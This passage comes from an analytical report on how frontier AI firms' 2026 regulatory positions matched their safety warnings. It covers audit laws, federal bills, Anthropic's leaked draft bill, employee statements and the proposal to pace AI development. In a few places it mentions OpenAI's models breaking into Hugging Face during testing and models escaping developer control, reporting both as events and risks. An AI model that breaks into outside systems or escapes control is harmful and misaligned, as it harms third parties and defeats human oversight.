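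On July 14, Hassabis published his version, which was also modeled on FINRA. Laboratories would at first voluntarily share models with the proposed body up to 30 days before release, and he hoped it would be working before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The reviews could later become a condition of selling a model, and the body could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks, as Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reported. Hassabis went further than Google on both points.

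Under the separate-departments explanation, Google's lobbyists and DeepMind's scientists should want very different policies. In this case, Google and Hassabis published much the same design within three weeks of each other, though Hassabis's version was stronger. They may have worked on it together, or Google may have moved toward his position as the politics changed.

Zuckerberg's August essay rejects review before release. He would instead give the government partly trained models and technical staff. Pielemeier and colleagues quote his warning that delaying a release "even by a month" could make America lose its lead, and they note that he does not mention outside audits. Early access could be useful, since officials might get more than 30 days to fix vulnerable software. But a partly trained model may lack the ability that makes the finished one dangerous, and developers add many safeguards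 late. Officials also could not stop a release if they found something alarming, though they could prepare for it.

xAI is harder to place. Musk praised Hassabis's plan, as Axios reported, and so did Altman and Anthropic's Jack Clark. Praise for a rival's essay is a much smaller commitment than a plan of one's own, and a scheme that starts with voluntary reviews is easy to praise. Pielemeier and colleagues compared the five companies they judged most vocal about regulation, and chose Microsoft over xAI. Musk's comment suggests that he still favors some oversight, but not whether xAI would accept a blocked release.

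| Plan | Who tests | Can the state block a release? | Audits | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | A government agency or authorized private evaluators | Yes, for four kinds of danger | Regular published reviews | Override only with an equally strong federal law |
| OpenAI, June | CAISI | No | Yearly, plus periodic checks by certified assessors | Override on frontier safety once a federal framework exists |
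| Google, June | Developers certify themselves to an industry-funded body | No general power | Yearly, at first on whether a firm followed its own process | No explicit position |
| Hassabis, July | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | Not at first; approval could later become a condition of sale | Voluntary reviews that could become compulsory | Prefers one American standard |
| Meta, August | Government, with early access to models in training | No | None mentioned | Supported overriding them in 2025 |

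Axios called this a convergence, and the firms had converged on testing by outsiders. But they still disagreed about whether anyone should be able to stop a release, almost as much as they had over SB 1047.

### Audits in Illinois and Massachusetts

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Auditors will check whether a company follows its own safety framework, but not whether the framework is adequate. The audits close one gap in SB 53, which relies on the company's word, but a developer can still pass by following a weak framework.

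Amodei claims that Anthropic helped pass SB 315, and OpenAI backed the bill by name on June 3, before it became law. OpenAI had usually accepted rules only once they were unavoidable, so this early support counts in its favor. But OpenAI gave up little by backing the bill, because it resembled what the company was about to ask of Congress, and the first audit was more than a year away.

A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would go further by requiring large developers to hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months, and it put Anthropic at odds with OpenAI and Google, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Published positions suggest that Anthropic supported the proposal and OpenAI opposed it. In its framework, Anthropic calls for regular independent reviews of risk. Lehane had written for OpenAI in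 July that states should copy the three existing laws and should not "conduct highly technical reviews," and he warned of "policy creep."

The frequency matters because developers release new models several times a year. A yearly audit may come after a company's most dangerous model is already obsolete, or miss one released the week after. Evaluations every four months would take more of a company's staff time, but would also let evaluators see models in development. A yearly check also seems slow if AI is beginning to speed up its own development, as both Anthropic and OpenAI said in June.

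OpenAI apparently objected to Massachusetts going beyond other states, rather than to state regulation as such. It had raised the broader objection against SB 1047 and SB 53, but it had since supported a state audit law in Illinois. OpenAI could answer that it wants frequent checks from CAISI-certified assessors and merely objects to Massachusetts ordering them, and its blueprint does ask for "periodic" assessments of this type. But opposing only a state that goes further than the others in practice lets the least demanding of the large states set the standard.

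### The federal bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill in early June and introduced a version of it in July as the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, CAISI would license auditors, who would judge whether a company's precautions were adequate as well as whether it had followed its own plan. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* rates the audit provision above Illinois's law, although the draft would not require a company to follow an auditor's advice.

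Lehane called the proposal "a productive step forward" with many provisions "worthy of support," but he stopped short of endorsing it and didn't say which provisions OpenAI disliked. Anthropic had said in June that the government needed more power to block models than any proposal then in Congress would give it.

By December there were two stricter proposals. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to others. Neither these proposals nor the FRONTIER Act had become law. The FRONTIER Act would originally have overridden state laws on frontier AI, but by December Trahan had revised it so that, like the other two,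 it would not override stronger state laws.

The firms' own plans imply how they should respond to these bills. OpenAI should oppose the MONITOR Act, because its blueprint rules out approval by a government agency, even though Altman asked for licensing in 2023. Anthropic should support most of the SAFE AI Act. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Amodei, called for evaluators embedded in every frontier company. He might resist the bill's liability rule, since he thinks a company should pay only when it has failed to take reasonable care. If Anthropic fought the bill over something else, its support for strict rules would look less sincere.

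### Anthropic's leaked draft

On October 16 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its terms. The government could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would need a federal court's approval. The draft would also have overridden state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

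Safety advocates were furious about Anthropic's draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. It let evaluators certify themselves and let AI companies pay them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. Both the draft and the October version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws such as SB 53, but the draft would also have stopped states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so with the state laws gone, only Congress could have tightened the rules.

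The draft also fell short of Anthropic's own framework. In June the company had asked for standards for evaluators and said Congress should override state laws only with a federal law at least as strong as the framework. OpenAI was now stricter than Anthropic on one point, because its blueprint has CAISI certify the assessors.

Court review could protect a developer from an official who used the power to block models as punishment. Anthropic had grounds to fear this, because the administration had blacklisted it early in 2026 and restricted access to its models that summer. Under the draft, the judge would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. But Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, noted that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving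 the model available. A judge could weigh that harm too and still protect developers from a vindictive official.

The draft had some merits. Hashim thinks it handled company security, escaped models and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act did.

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied within days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him at length. Cimino said that congressional offices had wanted to see the framework as a bill, and that the draft translated the framework's ideas but did not include everything Anthropic hoped for. He promised to rewrite the section on state laws so that states could still set standards for evaluators and require laboratories to be able to shut a model down. He defended the role of the courts but agreed that the bar could not be "so high that the power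 never gets used."

Cimino correctly said the thresholds came directly from California law, but that is a weak defense of using them in the draft. SB 53 uses them to define which dangers a company must write about in its safety plan, whereas the draft used them to determine when the government could act, where a high threshold does far more damage. Cimino accepted that it was probably time to review them.

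Mowshowitz objects to Cimino's comparison of AI to workplace safety and chemical hazards, where a mistake is bad but limited. He argues that the government has to stop a model that might escape control before debating the matter. He adds that an evaluator chosen by the laboratory might be the only person able to warn the government in time.

On November 30 Amodei proposed much stricter rules. He wanted licensed testers and a government able to block a company's training and internal use of a model as well as its release, according to passages quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). Decisions would go through a defined administrative process. Federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling," with states free to go further in most areas, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). A week later he said he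 had never read the October draft, that his staff had exceeded their task by writing a complete bill, and that the bill's language on state laws was too broad. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) also reports that he planned to join the lobbying himself.

This case fits the separate departments explanation best so far. The chief executive was warning about AI in essays while his lobbyists circulated a weak bill that he had not read, and the company's position hardened once he took an interest. The explanation was supposed to apply mainly to large firms like Google, but by late 2026 Anthropic was no longer small. The explanation is also convenient for a chief executive whose draft has just embarrassed him. Amodei said that Anthropic's position had never changed, which is hard to reconcile with Cimino's description of the draft as a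 translation of that position.

Fear of the administration explains the text of the draft better than investor pressure does, especially the ban on action by other agencies. The timing does make investor pressure more plausible for Anthropic than it was in 2024 or 2025. The draft leaked ten days before Anthropic's stock market filing, and Amodei's tougher principles appeared eleven days after the shares began trading. A company about to sell shares to the public might well prefer a law that almost never stops a product. However, Amodei had called for slowing down AI development in September, also before the listing, and investors had more reason to dislike that than a blocking power with strict conditions. Cimino's promise to revise the draft also came before the listing.

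### Why the firms moved together but not equally far

| Firm | Position in 2026 | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for a blocking power in June, circulated a weaker draft bill, then disowned parts of it | No gap in June; a gap in the autumn, which narrowed by December |
| OpenAI | Backed Illinois's audits and compulsory testing; apparently resisted the Massachusetts plan | Mild gap |
| Google DeepMind | Proposed an industry-funded body; Google apparently resisted the Massachusetts plan | Mild gap |
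| Meta | Opposed review before release | No gap, because Zuckerberg thinks delay worsens the danger he fears most |
| xAI | Musk praised Hassabis's plan | Too little evidence |

This report codes OpenAI and Google as having a gap because of their conduct in Massachusetts, where a binding rule was under consideration. It codes Anthropic as having one because, in the autumn, the company offered Congress a weaker text while the FRONTIER Act was pending. Having a weaker plan than a rival is not enough to count as a gap.

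OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all shifted toward mandatory testing or audits within about six weeks. New evidence could explain this, since every firm could see what Mythos Preview had done, but so could public pressure. Amodei wrote of a "remarkable public backlash" against leaving AI unregulated, and a White House order on testing came out in the same week as OpenAI's plan. Either cause would have moved the firms at about the same time, so the timing hardly helps to choose between them.

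OpenAI's history is a little more informative. The company tried to get out of a disclosure law in 2025, so its change in 2026 looks more like a response to politics, or to laws it could no longer stop, than the last step of a long-term plan. Anthropic's change fits the evidence account much better, at least until October.

The firms may also have preferred predictable rules to ad hoc intervention, since a company that already faces delays gives up less by asking for formal rules. Axios reports that in the weeks before Hassabis's essay, the federal government intervened twice to restrict or delay models, first Anthropic's and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6. These interventions probably came too late to explain the June plans, but Lehane complained in July about an "undefined federal process."

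Another possible explanation is regulatory capture. Axios notes that the three leading laboratories already have the lawyers and security teams that certification requires, while start-ups do not. Khan likewise thinks that audits and tests could be a barrier to any start-up about to reach the frontier. But Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds would exempt nearly all small companies, and OpenAI wanted compulsory tests only for the most capable systems. The explanation fits Google's design better. According to Tech Policy Press, industry representatives would help govern FARO, so established firms would have a say in the standards that newcomers must meet.

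None of this explains why the firms reached such different positions. They had all seen the same model find the same flaws, yet Anthropic concluded that the government should be able to block a release, OpenAI that it should give advice, and Meta that it should not delay any developer. Zuckerberg's belief that concentrated power is the worst danger is enough to explain Meta's position, but so is the company's lag behind its rivals. Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic is more useful, because in June both were near the front of AI development, both still needed investors, and a government power to block releases would have threatened their next models about equally.

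The remaining disagreement is mostly about the policy instrument. OpenAI thinks frequent releases make AI safer and does not want an agency to interrupt them, while Anthropic's chief executive thinks some models should not be released at all. Either view could be sincere. OpenAI's view also suits its business, since a company with a hugely popular consumer product loses more from a month's delay than from a critical report. In October, Anthropic's lobbyists, too, drafted a blocking power that would rarely block anything.

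## Disagreement inside the firms

If Amodei's account of the October draft is right, Anthropic had two policy positions that autumn, one in its chief executive's essays and another in the bill its lobbyists were showing to Congress. Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI or Google would not have revealed this, because such comparisons treat each firm as a single actor and can't distinguish a firm where one person warns and another lobbies from one where the same person does both.

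Comparing firms can test the separate departments explanation only indirectly, through its prediction that gaps should be common at firms with large, long-established lobbying operations. Of the five firms, only Google and Meta have such operations, and Meta's leaders did not accept the risk for most of the period, so Google is the only usable case. Better evidence comes from inside each firm: who gave the warnings, whether those people objected to the lobbying, and what happened when they did.

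### Two employee statements

Employees of frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. *Pacing the Frontier* warns that automated AI research might speed up development "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems," and asks the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing that research. The signatories wanted the option of a pause but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (quoted in Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

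The statement soon had 1,171 signatures, and 1,324 by August 2, according to the blogger Willison (2026). The list behind *Pacing the Frontier*, copied on the first day, has 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The other 18 came mostly from smaller companies, so xAI had very few signatories, if any. Nearly a quarter of the total signed anonymously.

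Many of the signatories were senior:

- **OpenAI:** Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist; Mark Chen, the chief research officer; and Saachi Jain, the head of safety
- **Anthropic:** Amodei and four other co-founders, including Jack Clark
- **Google DeepMind:** Jasjeet Sekhon, the chief strategy officer, and Anca Dragan, who leads Google's work on AI safety and alignment
- **Meta:** Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist, and Dawn Song, a vice president for AI research

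Altman, Hassabis and Lehane were not among the statement's named signatories on the first day. Altman's absence is little evidence that he disagreed with it, since he told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also officially endorsed the statement. An OpenAI researcher who signed it was therefore agreeing with the company's position.

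Signing the statement took a little more independence at Google and Meta. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that Meta declined to comment on it and Google did not immediately respond. Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, wrote in a personal comment that AI would soon bring "unprecedented social and safety risks." Two weeks later Zuckerberg, the chief executive, argued that America should not slow its laboratories. The two evidently disagree, but the separate departments explanation doesn't fit, because Zuckerberg set out the policy himself.

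The letter that employees published in September 2024, while SB 1047 was awaiting Newsom's decision, is a better test. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* cites a San Francisco Standard count showing that 37 of the 113 signatories worked for companies opposing the bill. The signatories called it "feasible and appropriate" for developers to test their most powerful models for severe harms and adopt safeguards, Axios reported. OpenAI's staff had particular reason to be careful, because the company had until recently made departing employees sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements or risk losing equity they had already earned.

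| Firm | Current staff who signed for SB 1047, 2024 | Firm's position on the bill | Staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, first day | Firm's position on the statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 | Opposed | 330 | Endorsed |
| Google DeepMind | 19 | Google opposed it unless amended | 191 (all of Google) | No immediate response |
| Meta | 3 | "Concerns" | 62 | Declined to comment |
| Anthropic | Not in the count, which covers opponents | Cautiously favorable | 533 | Endorsed |

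The 15 OpenAI employees who signed in 2024 contradicted their employer about a specific bill that could have become law within weeks. The 330 who signed in 2026 supported a fairly vague request that their employer had helped to word. The increase therefore doesn't show that worry at OpenAI grew twenty-two-fold. As evidence that researchers and lobbyists wanted different things, one signature from 2024 probably counts for as much as several from 2026.

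Neither number measures staff opinion, because the signatories selected themselves. Someone who didn't sign may have disagreed, feared for their career, found the statement too weak or never seen it. Employees who disagree strongly with a firm tend to leave. Jan Leike, who once co-led OpenAI's team on controlling AI far more capable than people, signed both statements, the second as an Anthropic employee. When people like him change jobs, a disagreement inside OpenAI becomes a difference between OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI's remaining staff look more united than its staff were before.

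The 2024 letter shows that some employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta publicly rejected their employers' position on a law about catastrophic risk. The separate-departments explanation can be true only if there is at least this much disagreement inside the firms.

### Hassabis and Legg at DeepMind, Pichai at Google

Hassabis has warned about AI's risks, while Pichai said in 2025 that the biggest risk could be missing out. Their colleagues differ in the same way. The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind's leaders regularly discuss extreme risks in interviews and that Google's leaders do not. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and also signed the extinction statement, said in 2025 that AI "can and should be regulated."

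Google's formal positions are much closer to Pichai's remark. It registered its opposition to SB 1047 unless the bill was amended, and in 2025 it asked the White House to replace state laws with a light federal framework. None of this strictly contradicts Legg, who did not say which regulation he wanted. But 19 DeepMind employees supported a specific bill that Google opposed.

This is the best example in support of the separate departments explanation, because Hassabis ran a laboratory inside a much larger company and Google's lobbyists answered to other people. It also raises a question about how to code Google, because Pichai, who runs the company, has given no warning comparable to Hassabis's. Part of the apparent gap may therefore be a disagreement between two executives, with the more powerful one less worried. That would explain only part of the gap, because Google DeepMind's Frontier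 Safety Framework, an official document, also describes severe risks.

In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as CEO of Google DeepMind and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over and reports directly to Pichai (*Turkish engineer named to lead Google DeepMind*, Hürriyet Daily News). Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, links the reorganization to delayed models and a series of departures, so policy was probably not the reason. Hassabis said that human-level AI was "close at hand" and that the change would let him concentrate on its broader development (*Alphabet AI Shakeup*, 2026).

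The move gives Hassabis, Google's best-known source of warnings, more time to warn and less control over what the company builds. If separating those roles causes the gap between warnings and policy positions, the gap should now widen. However, Google's June plan for an industry-funded regulator and Hassabis's July plan, both from just before the move, were nearly the same design, which is evidence against that explanation.

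### OpenAI's researchers and Chris Lehane

Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, came from politics, not AI research. Lapowsky's *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight* reports that he worked in the Clinton White House, helped Airbnb fight local housing rules, and set up the cryptocurrency super PAC Fairshake. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group critical of him, reports that OpenAI's federal lobbying rose from just under $1.8 million to nearly $3 million in 2025, his first full year there. Meta spent about twice that amount in a single quarter of 2026.

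Lehane's public line has mostly been about growth and competition. In its August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2025) warned against an AI version of the California Environmental Quality Act, a law that critics blame for slowing construction. In April 2026, after personal attacks on industry leaders, Lehane asked those leaders to tone down their rhetoric (Angelo, 2026). The request was understandable, but some OpenAI researchers continued to use strong language. In July, in personal comments on the employee statement, Leo Gao compared AI that builds better AI to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction." Micah Carroll, who works on misaligned AI, wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development."

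Altman moved closer to the researchers' position that month. He said the Hugging Face incident was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally," and that he had talked with White House officials about "the need to pace it as the models get more capable." On September 21 OpenAI called for a US-led global coalition on AI safety (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*).

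Lehane's emphasis remained different. In a memo about the 2028 election, he wrote that a moratorium on data centers could be "the 2028 version of the 2002 vote to go to war in Iraq" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI’s policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028*). He presumably meant that candidates who supported a moratorium would come to regret it. A Ukrainian report, *OpenAI вже намагається вплинути на вибори 2028 року в США* (Сизов, 2026), lists AI safety as one of his five priorities, alongside others such as education and protection for workers. Someone can want both more data centers and the ability to slow AI down, but people who took Gao's view would probably see some use in a limit on data centers and would be unlikely to compare it to the Iraq War.

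In May 2026, employees confronted Lehane at a tense meeting about OpenAI's relationship with the super PAC network that Brockman was funding, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Staff were also unhappy that OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. Within weeks, OpenAI had distanced itself from the network, stopped supporting the liability bill and endorsed SB 315, the Illinois audit law.

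The quick reversal suggests that OpenAI's position on the liability bill was never its considered view, which supports the separate-departments explanation. But researchers are expensive to replace, so OpenAI's leaders may have known about the position from the start and changed it only when they risked losing staff over it. Politics outside the company was also moving toward the new position.

Lehane adapted easily and began to describe strong state laws as a model for a federal one, an approach he called "reverse federalism." *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026) compares that phrase with the super PAC's campaign to override the states. Lehane had advised on setting up the super PAC network, though OpenAI says he has no current role in it.

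OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to the rival Guardrails Alliance, but $200,000 of that came from one research engineer, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, according to Fearn (2026) in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*. His donation shows how strongly he feels, but the total is very weak evidence that many of his colleagues agree with him.

In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI asked the public to judge its policy views by "what we say and do publicly." This standard is fair, and it makes Lehane's letters OpenAI's policy no matter how many researchers dislike them.

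Separate departments also can't explain most of OpenAI's earlier record. The company lobbied to narrow the EU's AI Act before Lehane arrived, and Altman himself favored the moratorium on state laws. The explanation works for the Illinois liability bill and perhaps for some of Lehane's rhetoric, but on the larger questions Altman both warned about the risks and resisted regulation.

### Anthropic, where the founders do both

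At Anthropic, the people who warn about AI risk have also set policy. Amodei signed the August 2024 letter on SB 1047, and Clark, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, led the company's policy work when it endorsed SB 53. If the gap between warnings and policy positions arises because separate departments handle them, it should be smaller at such a firm, and at Anthropic it has been. Besides endorsing SB 53, the company signed the European code in full and funded a campaign for regulation.

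Some of Anthropic's resistance to AI bills came from its founders. Jack Clark criticized the strict version of New York's RAISE Act, and the company asked for changes that would have weakened SB 1047 while Dario Amodei was warning about bioweapons. But the founders did not all take the same public position. Chris Olah, another co-founder, signed the employees' letter supporting SB 1047, which the company never formally endorsed.

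The October draft fits the explanation better, but it is one episode, and the main witness has an interest in how people see it. We would also expect a small gap at a firm whose leaders are more worried than their rivals, or one that sells its products partly on a reputation for safety.

xAI has a similar arrangement, since Musk both gives the warnings and decides what the company supports. In 2024 he endorsed SB 1047 and xAI's head of legal, Rob Keele, signed the employees' letter. xAI has had a mild gap at most, though its silence on later bills makes this weak support for the explanation.

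### Whether the separation is a choice

A chief executive can overrule a lobbying office. Altman is in charge of both Pachocki and Lehane, and Pichai is in charge of both DeepMind and Google's lobbyists. After dozens of their employees signed a public letter for SB 1047, neither could easily claim not to know that his researchers and lobbyists disagreed. If the disagreement continued for years after that, the chief executive chose to let it continue. The separation between departments would then explain only how the gap persists, and the reason for it would have to be one of the other explanations, such as investor pressure or a sincere belief that the laws were bad.

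Chief executives can be defended on the grounds that they have little time and delegate most things. A state bill may look minor to the head of a company as large as Google, and lobbyists can usually claim to know better than a scientist which laws will work or pass. This is a reasonable excuse for a gap that lasts a few weeks, as with Anthropic's draft, but a much weaker one for Google, which resisted EU duties on model developers in 2022 and was still asking the US government for light rules in 2025.

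Unlike Pichai and Altman, Hassabis could not overrule his company's lobbyists. He could argue with Google's lobbyists or with Pichai, and he may have done so privately. He could also have endorsed SB 1047 in his own name, as 19 people at his laboratory did.

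## The September 2026 call to slow AI development

On Saturday, September 12, 2026, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed it within nine hours. Hassabis did take a public side in his own name here, though on an essay rather than a bill. Zuckerberg rejected the essay's central idea three days later.

Pacing means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, by agreement or by law. It would go further than most of what lawmakers in California, New York and Brussels had asked for, since those laws left companies free to improve their models as quickly as they could. But no legislature had proposed Amodei's plan as a rule, so rejecting it would not show a gap between a firm's beliefs and its policy positions, and endorsing it would not close one. The endorsements are useful as evidence mainly because they let us check what the firms gave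 up afterwards.

### The pressure before the essay and the replies to it

*Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) recounts that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned days earlier, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives." The public was already nervous about the summer's hacks by OpenAI's models. With the midterm elections less than eight weeks away, members of Congress were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session and act on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal.

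*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei's essay appeared at 10 a.m. New York time and that Musk quoted it an hour later, writing "Dario is right." Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier," and at 7 p.m. Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

Only Musk's reply was very surprising. He had signed the 2023 pause letter but stayed out of the industry's more recent calls for a slowdown. Altman had talked about pacing since July, when OpenAI endorsed the employees' statement. According to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), Lehane wrote for OpenAI days before the essay that the company would promote shared international methods for judging when to slow down or halt, and would accept slower progress as a result. Hassabis's July plan for a standards body already included coordinated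 slowdowns.

Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms others would set. This is plausible, and executives would have had this motive whether or not they were sincere.

### The three steps

Amodei divided his plan by who would have to agree to it.

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outsiders ongoing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
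2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress."
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China's, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to hosting the evaluators immediately, whatever its rivals did, and asked governments to require the same of other companies. The evaluators would get offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The limits on progress depended on other companies and on government support, because some forms of coordination raise legal problems.

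Amodei also ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty. A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. A "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be hardest. He compared this limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side with a deterrent.

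The plan doesn't require any company to stop training models. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. But he concedes that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will overtake them. If that lead is shorter than a year, coordination among American companies can't provide the extra time he wants, and the plan depends on its hardest step.

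### How well collective action explains the endorsements

If firms refuse to slow down only because their rivals won't, they should agree once their rivals do. The response to Amodei's essay is weak evidence of this. Three chief rivals, or their best-known scientists, endorsed it within a day, but Altman and Hassabis had taken similar positions before it was published, so their speed mostly shows that they had an answer ready. Nine hours was also far too short for anyone to find out whether the others would slow down.

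A simple game with invented payoffs shows when such promises matter. Two firms each choose to pace or to race. Each gets 3 if both pace and 1 if both race. If only one races, the firm that paces gets 0. Suppose the firm that races gets 4. A firm that thinks its rival will pace with probability p expects 3p from pacing and 4p + (1 − p) = 3p + 1 from racing. Racing is better for every value of p, so a rival's promise doesn't change the firm's best choice, and only an enforceable limit can help.

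Now suppose that racing alone is worth only 2, because the firm's leaders would rather share a safe outcome than win a dangerous one. Racing then yields 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1, and pacing is better whenever p is above one half. In this case, one firm's promise to pace can change what the other firm does, if the other firm believes it.

Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in without waiting for other companies, but it made slowing down, the more burdensome step, conditional on its rivals. The collective action explanation predicts this pattern, since letting evaluators in does not by itself slow a company down. Amodei also calls embedded evaluators the key to making any pacing promise verifiable, so in the game's terms they could raise p.

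Altman's reply fits less well with the idea that companies feel trapped in a race. He called embedded evaluators a "great idea," promised that OpenAI would have them too, and said that the company could start on safety without a new law or an exemption from antitrust rules. A chief executive who felt trapped would have had good reason to say that it could not. He may have meant only measures that OpenAI could take alone, such as monitoring its models more closely. But he acknowledged that these have "significant costs" and would slow progress.

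### Zuckerberg's refusal

On September 15 Zuckerberg wrote that every laboratory already has a duty and a motive to go no faster than it safely can. He expects laboratories to do so because people won't want agents that are misaligned with them and don't do what they ask, and because companies face "significant liability" for harm, as quoted in ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026).

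As an example, he wrote that Meta had held back its AI agent, Muse, for several months to make it safer, without first asking its rivals to do the same. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, made a similar argument that day, saying companies should pause if a product is unsafe and otherwise "run as fast as they can."

The argument from demand is strong for faults that customers notice, because an agent that empties its owner's bank account will not sell. It is weaker for harm to other people, and weaker still for models that a company has not released. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing, the victim was not a customer, and there was no product that customers could stop buying. An obedient agent can also be dangerous if its owner wants to attack someone.

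Liability covers harm to strangers, but it is weakest at deterring the worst outcomes. Anthropic's proposal for SB 1047 had the same weakness. Amodei wants to keep liability but thinks it is insufficient. He asks for "regulation *in addition to* existing product liability rules" in a passage from the November essay that Mowshowitz quotes.

The Muse delay deserves some weight because Meta gave up months of sales in a market where Zuckerberg thinks two months matter. It shows that a company can delay a consumer product without an agreement, but not that the company would delay research that outsiders can't see.

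Zuckerberg's refusal is consistent with his August essay. He ranks concentrated power above the other dangers, and an agreement among a few leading companies on how fast anyone may advance would concentrate it further. He also shares more of Amodei's worry than their dispute suggests. He told companies to commit "the significant majority of compute" to serving people instead of racing toward AI that improves itself. If every company did this, self-improvement would probably slow down. But no outsider would check, and a company with enormous computing power could keep this commitment while devoting a third of its compute to self-improvement.

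Meta's being behind in the race explains little by itself, since a firm that is behind could reject a slowdown or welcome one. xAI was also behind, and Musk took the opposite side from Meta, as he had on SB 1047 and on the safety chapter of the European code. The two owners' differing beliefs predict all three splits. But agreeing demanded much less of Musk than delaying Muse demanded of Meta, so the comparison is better evidence of what the two men think than of how careful their companies are.

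### OpenAI's decision not to list

The day before the essay appeared, Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. Fortune published the interview on Saturday.

Altman was in effect conceding that investor pressure exists, because OpenAI would have no reason to avoid public shareholders if they would not care about a few delayed models. But he also claimed that OpenAI could resist the pressure by choosing when to face it.

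The decision left OpenAI as dependent on outside money as before. By the end of September, the company was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Private investors can be more patient than stock market investors, but they still want a return. OpenAI had already warned in June that a listing might take a while.

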